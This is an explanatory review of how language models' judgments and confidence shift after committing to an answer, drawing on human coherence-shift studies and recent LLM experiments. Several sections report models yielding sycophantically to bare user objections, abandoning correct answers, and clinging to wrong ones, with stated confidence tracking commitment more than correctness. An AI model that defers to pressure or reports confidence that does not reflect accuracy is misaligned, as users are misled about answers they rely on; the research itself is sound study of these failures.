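# How Language Models' Judgments Change After They Commit to an Answer

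## Commitment effects in people and how language models are tested for them

A language model, the kind of program behind chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by continuing the text it receives. People ask these systems for judgments, such as which diagnosis is most likely or whether a broken promise was excusable, and then ask how sure the system is and why it answered as it did. A commitment effect is a change in a model's later judgments caused by an answer or stance it has already given or formed. Psychologists studied such changes in people for decades before anyone looked for them in models, and researchers now draw heavily on the psychologists' tests when they test models.

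### The Quest case

The best human experiment for comparison is a mock lawsuit. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (Holyoak and Simon, 1999), 54 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, acted as judges. Before hearing of any lawsuit, they rated a series of statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each statement came with its own unrelated short story or policy question. One statement concerned the motives of an investor who had spread bad news about a company, and another concerned how closely the Internet resembles a newspaper.

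After a few minutes on an unrelated puzzle, the students read the case. Quest, a struggling software company, was suing a shareholder named Jack Smith for libel. Smith had posted a gloomy message about the company on an electronic bulletin board for investors, the share price had collapsed, and Quest had gone bankrupt. The two sides disagreed on six points:

- whether the message was true
- whether the message or bad management sank the company
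- whether Smith acted from spite or to protect other investors
- whether he broke a company rule about notifying management first
- whether the law should regulate speech on the Internet
- whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not

The students gave a verdict and then rated the same points again, this time as arguments in the case.

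Holyoak and Simon converted the ratings to a score from −5 to 5, with higher scores favouring Quest. Their main analysis covers 48 students and excludes six who changed sides partway through. Of the 48, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Before the case, the future Quest supporters averaged 0.37 and the future Smith supporters −0.20, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Afterwards, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56, and the ratings on all six points had moved toward the verdict. Although the case was close enough to split the group almost evenly, three quarters of the students rated their confidence at one of the top two levels on a five-point scale.

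The ratings also became more correlated with one another. The six points and the verdict form 21 pairs. Only two had a significant positive correlation before the case, and 20 did after it. The two analogies show the change most clearly. At the start, students who thought the Internet resembled a newspaper were, if anything, slightly more likely to think it also resembled a telephone system (a correlation of 0.28). By the end, the correlation was −0.65, meaning that students who accepted one comparison tended to reject the other.

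To find out when the ratings shifted, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students to delay their verdict until they heard how another judge had ruled in a related case. While they waited, these students stated a "preliminary leaning" and rated the points. The experimenters then announced that the other ruling would not come, and collected final verdicts and a last set of ratings. Essentially all of the shift had happened by the interim ratings. Holyoak and Simon conclude that the ratings and the verdict form together, and that people do not simply adjust their ratings after deciding. This conclusion is a little weaker because the students wrote down their leaning just before the interim ratings, so they had already committed themselves to some degree. Holyoak and Simon point out that six of the 30 later switched sides, which suggests the leanings were not firm decisions. That seems right, but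 the design cannot separate the effect of having a leaning from the effect of writing it down.

Another problem is that the students were grouped by the verdict they chose, so a prior difference between the groups might explain both the verdict and the ratings. Students who later sided with Quest did, in fact, already look more favorably on regulating the Internet. In a later experiment, Holyoak and Simon therefore influenced the verdict themselves. They gave 32 students a version in which Smith had a history of harming companies, and another 32 a version in which he was a constructive critic. In the first group 78% decided for Quest, compared with 28% in the second. Smith's history bears directly on his motive, but the average rating of the other points also moved, from near zero to 0.93 in the first group and −0.71 in the second. The effect was clear for the questions of fact, but the shifts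 on free speech and on the newspaper analogy were not statistically significant on their own.

### Evidence and verdict adjusting to each other

Holyoak and Simon explain their results by parallel constraint satisfaction, a mathematical model of judgment in which evidence and conclusions adjust to one another until they form a consistent pattern. In the model, each claim in the case has a level of acceptance. When acceptance of one claim rises, acceptance of the claims it supports rises too, and acceptance of the claims it conflicts with falls. Influence runs both ways, so greater acceptance of "Smith was spiteful" strengthens "Quest should win", which in turn strengthens "Smith was spiteful" and also "the Internet is like a newspaper". All the levels adjust at the same time until they stop changing, at which point one verdict and its supporting claims have high acceptance and the rival set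 has low acceptance.

Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, illustrate the same process with a badly written three-letter word. The first and last letters could each be a B or a D, and the middle one could be an E or an F. Only BED is an English word, so readers see BED, and that conclusion makes the ambiguous letters it was based on look like a clear B, E and D. Simon and Read stress that this process is usually a strength, since it lets people act on messy information, but it leads to error when something irrelevant or overweighted dominates the network. They add that strongly held beliefs resist the pressure better than weak ones, which is one reason an ambiguous case about a then unfamiliar technology suited the purpose.

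Holyoak and Simon also ran such a network on a computer. They started it with weak opinions that had no overall direction, apart from a slightly stronger one against Internet regulation, and it settled firmly on a verdict for Smith with every pro-Smith argument accepted. The process can therefore produce the pattern seen in the students. The simulation is weaker evidence that the students' minds worked this way, because Holyoak and Simon chose the links in the network themselves.

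### Effects that are easy to confuse

The movement in the Quest ratings is a coherence shift, the human tendency to re-evaluate separate pieces of evidence so that they fit an emerging verdict. To detect one, an experimenter must collect ratings of the individual pieces. Later work with legal cases also found coherence shifts. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (Simon, Snow and Read, 2004) reports that the pattern of the shifts stayed the same when the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof varied, and that when people changed their preferred decision, their view of the facts changed with it.

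According to cognitive dissonance theory, a conflict between a person's attitudes and actions causes discomfort, which leads the person to change their attitudes. Studies usually measure the person's attitude to the subject as a whole. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, describe the standard procedure, called induced compliance. For example, someone who opposes a government health insurance scheme agrees to write an essay in favour of it, and afterwards likes the scheme better. The change is larger, or appears only, when the writer believes they freely chose to write the essay.

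Dissonance and coherence shifts are related mechanisms. Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, trace constraint satisfaction models back to the consistency theories of mid-century social psychology, including dissonance theory. Shultz and Lepper (1996), in *Cognitive Dissonance Reduction as Constraint Satisfaction*, reproduced the main dissonance findings with a constraint satisfaction network, which in several cases fitted the human data better than dissonance theory did. In practice, studies of the two differ in what they measure, and dissonance theory also claims that inconsistency causes discomfort.

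Choice-supportive bias is greater confidence in an option because one has chosen it, without new evidence. Memory researchers use the term slightly differently. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in their usage, people who have picked one of two options later credit good features to the one they picked and bad features to the one they turned down. Confirmation bias concerns information that arrives after a view is in place. To test for it, an experimenter supplies new evidence on both sides and checks whether people give more weight to the evidence that agrees with them. Someone could become much surer of an option because they chose it and still weigh new evidence fairly, which would be a strong choice-supportive bias without confirmation bias.

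### What a language model has to work with

A language model takes some text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats these steps with the longer text until the reply is complete.

A language model's context window is all the text it can read when it produces its next word, including its own earlier replies. In an ordinary conversation, the model has no other record of what it said, and its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while it answers. A verdict it gave two messages ago affects its next message because the words are still in the context window.

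Chat systems divide this text into turns, with markers that show whether the user or the model (the "assistant") wrote each part. Because the markers are also text, an experimenter can write anything into an assistant turn, or move a model's real answer into a user turn. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, a 2026 study of six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), found that models gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers placed in a user turn.

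The software usually picks each next word partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently even when nothing has influenced it. An experimenter who counts changed answers needs to know how many would have changed anyway.

Many models also write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes the final answer. The answer may already be fixed when the writing starts, in which case the reasoning did not produce it. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers* (2026) found that when models answered questions from supplied documents, their beliefs before and after a chain of thought were highly correlated. This suggests that the reasoning often rationalized a belief the documents had already produced.

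These mechanics offer a more mundane explanation for almost every commitment effect. If a context window contains a page of praise for a politician, the most likely continuation is more praise. This is a context effect, a change in a model's output caused by text in its context window, regardless of who wrote it. Claiming that a commitment effect depends on the answer being the model's own goes further and requires stronger evidence.

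### Three measurements and an eraser

A clean test has the same structure as the Quest case. The experimenter records a judgment before the commitment, the commitment itself, and a later judgment on something the verdict does not logically settle.

The judgment taken before the commitment shows whether the model's view changed afterwards. Without it, experimenters can't tell whether a model rates the evidence in line with its verdict because it committed to that verdict or because it reasoned from the evidence in the first place. With a model, this judgment should come from a separate conversation, because asking for it can change the model's later answers. *Ask WhAI* (2025), a study of models playing medical specialists, describes a case in which a model first gave a diagnosis and then had to justify its belief in a specific one. Its stance moved from caution towards belief, though nobody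 had asked it to revise anything. Some experimenters use a comparison group instead of a before-rating. Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write about the normal distribution in the control condition, so that they could see how it rated Vladimir Putin when it had not just argued for or against him. A comparison group works well for measuring average changes but can't show which individual judgments changed.

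The commitment can be a verdict the model reaches itself or one the experimenter assigns. Assigning it at random removes the worry about prior differences between groups, much as the two versions of Smith did, but an assigned answer may not count as the model's own.

Choosing the later judgment takes the most care. If a model finds Smith liable and is then asked whether he did anything wrong, a "yes" shows only that it can avoid contradicting itself. A better question is whether the Internet resembles a newspaper, since someone could find for either party and answer it either way. Simon and Read describe it as a key feature of the human studies that the items are virtually independent of one another at the start, so any link that appears later must come through the decision. Holyoak and Simon also shuffled their questions between ratings. There is good reason to do the same with models, because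 *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers* found that putting the supportive half of a balanced set of evidence first kept models closer to their prior belief.

Models also allow a control that people do not. People remember giving a verdict, and no instruction can return them to the state they were in before deciding. Their memory of that state is also unreliable. When Holyoak and Simon asked students about half an hour later to reproduce their original ratings, the recalled ratings had drifted towards the verdict. Smith supporters had started at −0.34 but remembered −0.81.

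With a model, the experimenter can delete the earlier answer before asking again. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and recorded the probability the model gave to each option. In a second prompt, the model's earlier turn either still contained its answer or had "xx" in its place. The prompt also included advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed, disagreed or was blanked out. When both the answer and the advice were blanked out, any change of answer must have come from sampling or from small differences in wording, so this version gives the baseline for random change. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, 2,000 questions in each of 36 versions, and the model had no memory of the other versions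 when it answered.

Erasing the answer removed only the content of the commitment, because the second prompt still stated that the model had given an answer and that "xx" had replaced it. More importantly, this method can't show the effect of an answer the model never wrote down. The Quest students' ratings had moved before they gave a firm verdict. To look for something similar in a model, researchers have to examine its chain of thought partway through or the internal activity that precedes its answer.

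### Four outcomes

Experimenters have measured several things after a model commits to an answer: its confidence in the answer, its attitude to the subject, the reasons it gives, and its ratings of individual pieces of evidence. A change in one of these is not evidence of a change in the others.

An experimenter can measure a model's confidence by asking for a number or a label, which gives stated confidence, or by reading off the probability the model assigned to its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) shows that these two measures can predict different things. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, and only later learned that they could either send the answer to a user or withdraw it. Kumaran then measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and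 1 is perfect. Across four models answering without extended reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B), output probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, while confidence stated as a label scored between 0.53 and 0.65. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer than whether the answer was right, typically by 0.13. Output probabilities were almost no better at predicting one than the other.

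A model might withdraw any answer it rated below some cut-off, in which case stated confidence would predict withdrawal even if it were a poor estimate of whether the answer was true. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that output probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model later withdrew its answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was correct. The split between standing by an answer and being right also appeared in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. If stated confidence rises after a model commits, the rise may therefore reflect readiness to stand by the answer more than a higher estimate that it is true.

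Attitude is a simpler measure, usually a rating of a person or policy, but it has no correct value, so an experimenter who shows that an attitude changed cannot easily show that it became less accurate.

A model's reasons need a separate test, because it can give a fluent explanation that has little to do with its choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) have models choose repeatedly between two profiles with graded attributes, so that they can compare the attribute a model names as most important with the pattern of its choices.

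The Quest case measured ratings of individual pieces of evidence, the outcome that work on models measures least often. The experiment by Zhuang and colleagues comes fairly close. A model chose between two candidates, each with three good traits, three bad ones and three neutral ones, and a model then interpreted the neutral traits in light of the decision. GPT-4o scored how favourable each interpretation was. Most of the 19 models described the chosen candidate's neutral traits in approving or even-handed terms, and all of them described the rejected candidate's neutral traits negatively. But nobody had rated those traits before the choice. A model could have rejected a candidate partly because it already rated that candidate's "neutral" traits slightly lower, and the results would look much the same.

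## How seeing its earlier answer changes a model's confidence

Confidence has the best-controlled evidence of the four outcomes because Kumaran and colleagues ran a two-turn experiment in which they either showed a model its first answer or erased it. They found that models became too sure of a first answer they could see but gave way too easily when someone disagreed.

### The two-turn experiment

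Each trial begins with a question such as "What is the latitude of Ban Pa Sak?" and two options, here 16.8 and 25.3. The wrong option is about 50% above or below the true latitude, a gap chosen so that the model would be right roughly three quarters of the time. The model must reply in a fixed one-line form ending in "a" or "b", so it cannot reason in writing.

The second prompt shows either the letter the model chose first or "xx" in its place. It then introduces a fictitious adviser, described as a language model with the same training data and an accuracy between 50% (pure guessing) and 100%. The 36 versions of the prompt combine two ways of displaying the first answer, three kinds of advice (opposing, supporting or blank) and six levels of accuracy. The prompt ends with a statement that the model can change its answer.

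The raw output probabilities of "a" and "b" were too extreme to serve as confidence scores, so Kumaran and colleagues softened them with a scaling factor chosen on 40,000 other questions. After this correction, confidence and accuracy differed by 0.09 on average. The researchers tracked confidence in the option the model chose first, even if the model later switched to the other. If a model starts at 0.80 for one option and ends at 0.63 for the other, its confidence in the first option has dropped from 0.80 to 0.37.

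### Results for Gemma 3 12B

Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when that answer was shown. With opposing advice, these rates were 85.0% and 39.2%.

When the model could see its earlier answer, it changed that answer only if the adviser disagreed. It made no changes in the 24,000 trials where the adviser agreed or gave a blank answer. When the earlier answer was hidden and the advice was blank, the reported averages imply that the model changed about 12% of its answers. This is the baseline rate of random change, and it fell to zero when the answer was visible.

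Showing the model its earlier answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21, after adjusting for the effects of the advice. The versions with blank advice give the clearest comparison because they contain no new information. In those versions, the model's final confidence was, on average, almost exactly right when its answer was hidden and 0.21 too high when it was visible.

The effect extends beyond questions about latitude. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on four-option trivia questions, where showing Gemma its first answer multiplied the odds in favour of that answer by about four. The same statistical model also closely fitted Gemma's confidence and changes of mind on school mathematics problems.

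### How far advice should move a model

Bayes' rule gives the confidence a reasoner should have after receiving new information, based on its earlier confidence and the source's reliability. Suppose the model is 80% sure of 16.8, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks 25.3. Out of 100 such questions, the model is right on 80, and the adviser wrongly disagrees on 30% of those, or 24. The model is wrong on the other 20, and the adviser rightly disagrees on 70% of those, or 14. They disagree 38 times, and the model is right in 24 of them, so its confidence should fall from 80% to 63%.

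For a confidence of p and an opposing adviser with accuracy a, the new confidence should be:

p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a)

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence after opposing advice, on average, 2.58 times as much as it should have under this rule. In the example, its confidence in its first answer should fall by 0.17. The average overreaction would lower it by about 0.43, to 0.37, so the model would then be more confident in the adviser's option even though the evidence still favours its own.

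Supporting advice had nearly the right effect, moving confidence 1.095 times as far as it should have. If the same adviser had picked 16.8, confidence should have risen from 0.80 to 0.90, and with the average reaction it would have risen to 0.91.

The ratio of 2.58 is an average over many levels of confidence and adviser accuracy, so it is only a rough guide to any single case. The confidence levels at which the model switched answers are more informative. With two options, a reasoner following Bayes' rule switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy carries no information, so it should not change the reasoner's confidence at all. Gemma 3 12B switched more often than not when its confidence was below 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 0.92 for one with 60%, and 0.96 for one with 70%.

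The formula assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, while the prompt describes an adviser with the same training data. This doesn't defend the model's behaviour in the example, because if the two tended to make the same mistakes, disagreement from the less reliable one should move the model even less. Another possible defence is that the model may be treating the sentence inviting it to change its answer as a hint that it should, rather than responding to the adviser's stated accuracy. The experiment can't rule this out, but the stated accuracy clearly had some influence, since the model switched more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher.

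Telling a model to follow Bayesian updating does not reliably make it do so. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models play a courtroom game with prosecution and defence. By default, the models approximated Bayesian updating well, but they deviated from it in predictable ways, even when the prompt told them to follow it.

When the first answer was visible and the advice opposed it, the boost in confidence from seeing the answer partly cancelled the model's overreaction to the advice. That overreaction was still about twofold after Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost. In the worked example, a fall of 0.34 and a boost of 0.21 would leave confidence at 0.67, close to the correct 0.63. In the actual results, confidence under opposing advice was on average 0.30 too low with the answer hidden and only 0.09 too high with it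 shown. Hiding a model's earlier answer would therefore remove the boost but leave nothing to offset the overreaction to opposing advice.

### Other models

Kumaran and colleagues ran the experiment on four more models. Each version had 500 questions, or 150 for o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. They gave GPT-4o and o1-preview harder questions because GPT-4o had scored 93% on the originals.

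| Model | Fewer changed answers when shown (percentage points) | Changed under opposing advice, hidden / shown | Confidence added by showing | Movement relative to Bayes' rule, opposing / supporting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 85.0% / 39.2% | 0.21 | 2.58 / 1.095 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 73.8% / 39.2% | 0.20 | 3.40 / 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 87.9% / 83.8% | 0.14 | 2.44 / 1.08 |
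| o1-preview | 24.5 | 81.8% / 36.2% | not measured | not measured |

OpenAI did not give access to o1-preview's output probabilities, so the model's confidence is unknown. The remaining model, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model, couldn't follow advice. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%).

GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret than those of the Gemma models. When its answer was hidden and the advice was blank, it changed 35.2% of its answers, and its confidence in its first choice ended up 0.15 too low, although it had received no new information. Being told that "xx" had replaced its answer, and that it could change that answer, may have been enough to cause these shifts. Some of the difference between hiding and showing the answer may therefore come from the replacement rather than from whether the model could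 see its answer.

### Copying and other explanations

When Gemma 3 12B sees its earlier answer, it evidently still reads the question rather than just copying the letter shown. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a task the model could solve every time, deciding which of two two-digit numbers is even. In an added condition, the second prompt always showed the wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of right answers when those were visible.

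This rules out blind copying, but it is weak evidence about the main experiment. A model that can easily identify the even number will strongly favor the right letter over a wrong one. It has only a weak leaning on the latitude of a little-known town, so it might well copy whatever letter it is given. Even on the easy task, the model kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. A better test would have put randomly chosen answers into the model's turn on the latitude questions.

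Copying under uncertainty would also change what the confidence figures mean. On the first turn, the probability of writing "b" reasonably measures the model's confidence that "b" is correct, and Kumaran and colleagues checked it against actual accuracy. On the second turn, with "My answer is b" already in the context, the same probability also reflects how likely the model is to repeat itself. Part of the 0.21 rise could therefore come from repetition rather than a change in the model's estimate that "b" is correct.

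Other evidence makes this a serious possibility. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) measured confidence in several ways during the same conversations. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the probability of the answer's wording often rose on the same turns that the model's stated confidence fell. Tran links the first measure to how fluently the model repeats itself and the second to the number of turns. Seeing its answer could therefore raise the first measure without raising a model's stated confidence. A rise in stated confidence would also need careful interpretation, because Kumaran found that it predicts whether a model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

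Another explanation is that models favour information in the context window over knowledge stored in their parameters. In the main experiment, the window contained the first answer but not the latitudes. To test this explanation, Kumaran and colleagues put 400 invented cities with four-letter names, along with their latitudes, into the prompt. Accuracy was 76.0%, about the same as before. The model still changed fewer of its answers when it could see them (17.2%) than when it couldn't (33.2%).

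The effect persists when the facts and the first answer are both in the context window. The paper is inconsistent about whether it shrinks. The main text reports no significant difference from the original experiment, but a figure caption describes the bias as significantly lower. The gap between hiding and showing the first answer was 16.0 points here and 19.4 in the original, so most of the effect remained either way. The facts were still harder to use than the first answer, because the model had to find a city among 400 entries, which it often got wrong, while its earlier answer was a single letter just above the new question.

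The effect disappeared when the prompt credited the first answer to another model, which is hard to explain by copying alone.

### When an earlier answer counts as evidence

Becoming more confident after seeing one's own earlier answer can be reasonable. A doctor who finds her own earlier diagnosis but has lost the test results should trust it to some extent, because it reflects evidence she no longer has. An earlier answer is also informative for someone whose judgment varies from day to day, because a second attempt that agrees with the first is a little like a second opinion.

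The case is different for a reasoner who still has all the same information and can repeat the same calculation. Gemma 3 12B is nearly in this position because its parameters had not changed, the question was still in its context window, and it gave its first answer without any written reasoning that could have been lost. Sampling made the first answer partly random, but that randomness provides no evidence about where a town is.

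The model's confidence was about right before it saw its first answer and too high afterwards, because seeing the answer raised its confidence without making the answer more accurate. The average gain was 0.21. Even if the first answer had come from an unrelated model of equal skill, with both models right 75% of the time, agreement should have raised confidence only from 0.75 to 0.90, a gain of 0.15. This comparison is rough, because the same advice would justify a larger gain for a less confident model (0.25 if it started at 0.50).

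The argument is weaker for reasoning models. If a system keeps a model's answer but discards the chain of thought behind it, the model on its next turn is like the doctor without the test results. So some of o1-preview's tendency to keep a visible answer could be reasonable, at least if the second prompt included its answer but not its chain of thought, as the published prompts suggest.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models use the visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that produced it. They compare this with an experiment in which people watched moving dots, judged their general direction, and then estimated it precisely. The estimates were biased towards the first judgment, as if people had remembered that judgment and discarded some of what they had seen. Discarding details saves effort for a person with limited memory, but a language model that still has the whole question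 in its context window has less need to do so.

If models treated earlier answers as evidence, an answer to one question should shift their answers to related questions in a sensible direction. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 open-weight models by placing a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn and then asking another question about the same subject. For example, the first question might be whether chess is a sport and the second whether it is physically demanding. The inserted word shifted the next answer in every model, but often toward the opposite answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, an earlier "Yes" made another "Yes" more likely for only 19% of question pairs.

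Some opposite shifts make sense, since a sport is less likely to be mainly a hobby. But in one version of Qwen3 4B, the share of pairs with a same-direction shift rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong changed the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation) from "answer as a survey respondent" to "answer as a helpful assistant". It is hard to see why chess being a sport should have opposite implications for its other qualities depending on whether a respondent or an assistant is answering. A respondent's answers might reveal what sort of person is speaking, which could explain some of the difference, but a reversal this large looks more like a learned habit of responding to earlier answers than a use of evidence.

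Models can stay close to an earlier attempt even when seeing it is of little use. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared small coding models that saw their own earlier program with models that started afresh. Those that saw it wrote near-identical solutions far more often. Asking them to reflect on why the program had failed helped somewhat, but at 1.5 billion parameters they still did 6.1 percentage points worse than models starting afresh. At 7 billion parameters the two methods did equally well, although reflection used two and a half times as much text.

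### When earlier answers meet outside evidence

In the two-turn experiment, the advice was only an answer letter and a stated accuracy. In practice, a challenge to a model's earlier answer usually includes a claim, a source and some evidence. Qi and Lerman (2026) studied such challenges in *Confident but Conflicted*, using 12 health claims. Four were clearly false (e.g. that childhood vaccines cause autism), four exaggerated a real effect, and four were reasonable claims stated in absolute terms.

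Qi and Lerman asked a model to rate its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale and explain why. The model then wrote a counter-claim to its own position, which they presented to it as new information. They attributed the counter-claim to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and attached one of four kinds of evidence, from a 24-person pilot study to a large randomized trial. Finally, the model rated the original claim again.

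Trust Elasticity is the number of steps the model moves towards the counter-claim, divided by the source level (1 to 4) times the evidence level (1 to 4). A two-step move in response to a professor (level 3) with a long-term study of 12,400 people (level 3) scores 2/9, or 0.22. Zero means the model did not move, and a negative score means it moved further from the counter-claim, which is called "backfire".

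| Model | Clearly false claims | Exaggerated claims | Absolute claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Grok-3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

All four models changed their judgments less on the clearly false claims than on the exaggerated or absolute ones. The largest open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B, was the easiest to persuade overall, so greater size did not make models more resistant here.

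The division makes the scores hard to interpret. A two-step move scores 2.0 when the source is the Reddit user with the pilot study and 0.125 when it is the World Health Organization with the randomized trial, so the average depends mostly on reactions to weak sources. A model that moved two steps for every source would average 0.54, which is Grok-3's score on the claim that the ketogenic diet makes calorie counting obsolete. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 1.49 on a claim about stretching before exercise, close to the 1.63 it would get by moving six steps, the full length of the scale, for every source. These figures suggest that on some claims the models moved because they were contradicted, and that who contradicted them made little difference.

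The study's appendix describes strong backfire, which seems to conflict with the main text's finding of no consistent backfire, but the main text is almost certainly right. For example, the appendix reports a score of −6 for Llama on stretching. True backfire can't reach −6, because a model that starts out neutral or already leaning one way can move at most three steps further in that direction. The negative signs probably come from scores that weren't adjusted for the model's starting position, in which case the "backfire" is actually persuasion.

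Qi and Lerman call this process the resolution of cognitive dissonance, but their design can't show what effect the earlier stance had. The second prompt always quotes the model's earlier rating and reasoning, so there is no comparison without them. Without that reminder, the models might have changed their ratings more, or by the same amount. The study is better evidence of how easily models yield than of how commitment affects them.

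Qi and Lerman also looked for signs of internal uncertainty that accompany larger shifts. Qwen shifted more when its stated confidence exceeded the certainty implied by its output probabilities, and Llama shifted more when the spread of its output probabilities changed more. Both correlations were below 0.2, so neither measure would help much in predicting whether a model will yield.

### Stubbornness and sycophancy in one model

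Users complain that models stick to their mistakes and also that they give in at the first objection. The two-turn experiment shows how one model can do both. GPT-4o changed 0.7% of its answers when it could see its own answer and received no advice, but 83.8% when its answer was still visible and it received opposing advice. Seeing the answer raises the model's confidence and disagreement lowers it, so whether the model changes its answer depends on which of the two is present and how strong each is.

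Kumaran and colleagues argue that this overreaction to opposing advice is not ordinary sycophancy, which would also lead a model to give too much weight to advice that agreed with it. These models barely did that. The researchers suspect that training on human ratings, which can reward deference, contributes to the overreaction, but they did not test models without such training.

Models can also be stubborn when the context window contains no earlier answer. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models single prompts in which a passage supported one answer and the user insisted on another, while the model's own knowledge supported a third. Qwen3.5-9B followed the passage in 44.0% of cases and the user in 22.5%. In the remaining third, it gave the answer it would have given anyway or some other answer. The passages were deliberately false, so a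 model that kept to the correct answer counted as stubborn.

Tran found the same in conversations. Qwen2.5-7B answered 81 trivia questions wrongly and repeated those answers when asked again. Asking further fixed two of them. Asking in a new chat, without the earlier answer, fixed none. These errors came from what the model had learned in training rather than from sticking to its earlier answer. Supplying the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95% of them, depending on the phrasing, but supplying a plausible wrong answer also changed many right answers to wrong ones.

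A newer model can keep outdated answers much more often on one kind of problem than on another. *DERELAB* (2026) reports how often models kept their first prediction after new information had changed the correct one. GPT-5.1 did so in 43% of conversations about default rules (rules that hold unless there is an exception) but only 5% of those about inheritance (which properties members of a category get from a broader one). Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, did so in 64% of the inheritance conversations. Without a version of the test that hides the first prediction, we can't tell from such rates how much of the persistence is due to commitment.

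Whether yielding to a challenge lowers a model's accuracy depends partly on how much the model can write before it answers. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens in reply, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The challenge contained no information, so the improvement must have come from the model's further reasoning.

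Lee's result seems to conflict with Tran's, in which a bare objection corrected almost no wrong answers. This is probably because Lee used multiple-choice questions, many of which a model can work out with more thought, while Tran asked for short facts that a model either knows or doesn't. The one-line replies in the two-turn experiment resemble Lee's short condition, so they may make disagreement look more harmful than it would be for a model that could reason at greater length.

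Lee also gives a rule for when challenging a model raises its accuracy. The model's initial accuracy must be below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects after a challenge and k is the share of right answers it abandons. The more accurate a model is initially, the more right answers it has to abandon. Qwen3-4B with long replies had an initial accuracy of 66%, below its break-even point of 76%.

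It is still unclear whether a model can be made less sycophantic without also making it less likely to correct its wrong answers. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity, which cut the rate at which it abandoned right answers under challenge from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the rate at which it corrected wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. He et al. had more success by having the model identify the user's pressure and the relevant passage, then weakening the influence of the pressure and strengthening that of the passage. When the two conflicted, Qwen3.5-9B then followed the user in 5.5% of cases, down from 22.5%, and the passage in 58.2%, up from 44.0%. Lee's intervention acted on the model's general tendency to change its answer and was tested without room for reasoning. The method of He et al. could reduce one failure without worsening the other probably because it treats pressure and evidence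 as separate inputs.

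## Whether the earlier answer must be the model's own

Gemma 3 12B kept its first answer far more often when that answer was visible. This may be a plain context effect, in which any letter printed above the question would have had the same influence, whoever chose it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues repeated the two-turn experiment but told the model that the first answer came from someone else.

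### The authorship condition

The new prompt attributed the first answer to "LLM 1", a different model of similar size. It called the adviser "LLM 2" and gave the model the option to change LLM 1's answer. The model changed 31.3% of answers when they were hidden and 33.2% when they were shown, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the original experiment, showing the answer had cut the rate of changes by more than half.

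This result counts against simple anchoring, in which a judgment drifts towards whatever value the judge has just seen. The prompt still displayed an answer letter, and anchoring should occur no matter whom the answer is attributed to. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency.

However, the prompt that attributed the answer to LLM 1 also stated that LLM 1's accuracy was "unknown", while the original prompt contained no such warning about the model's own answer. The model may have ignored LLM 1's answer because of the warning, not because it came from another model. A fairer test would give both answers the same warning or the same stated accuracy. The result is good evidence against automatic anchoring, but weaker evidence that the model favours an answer because it is its own.

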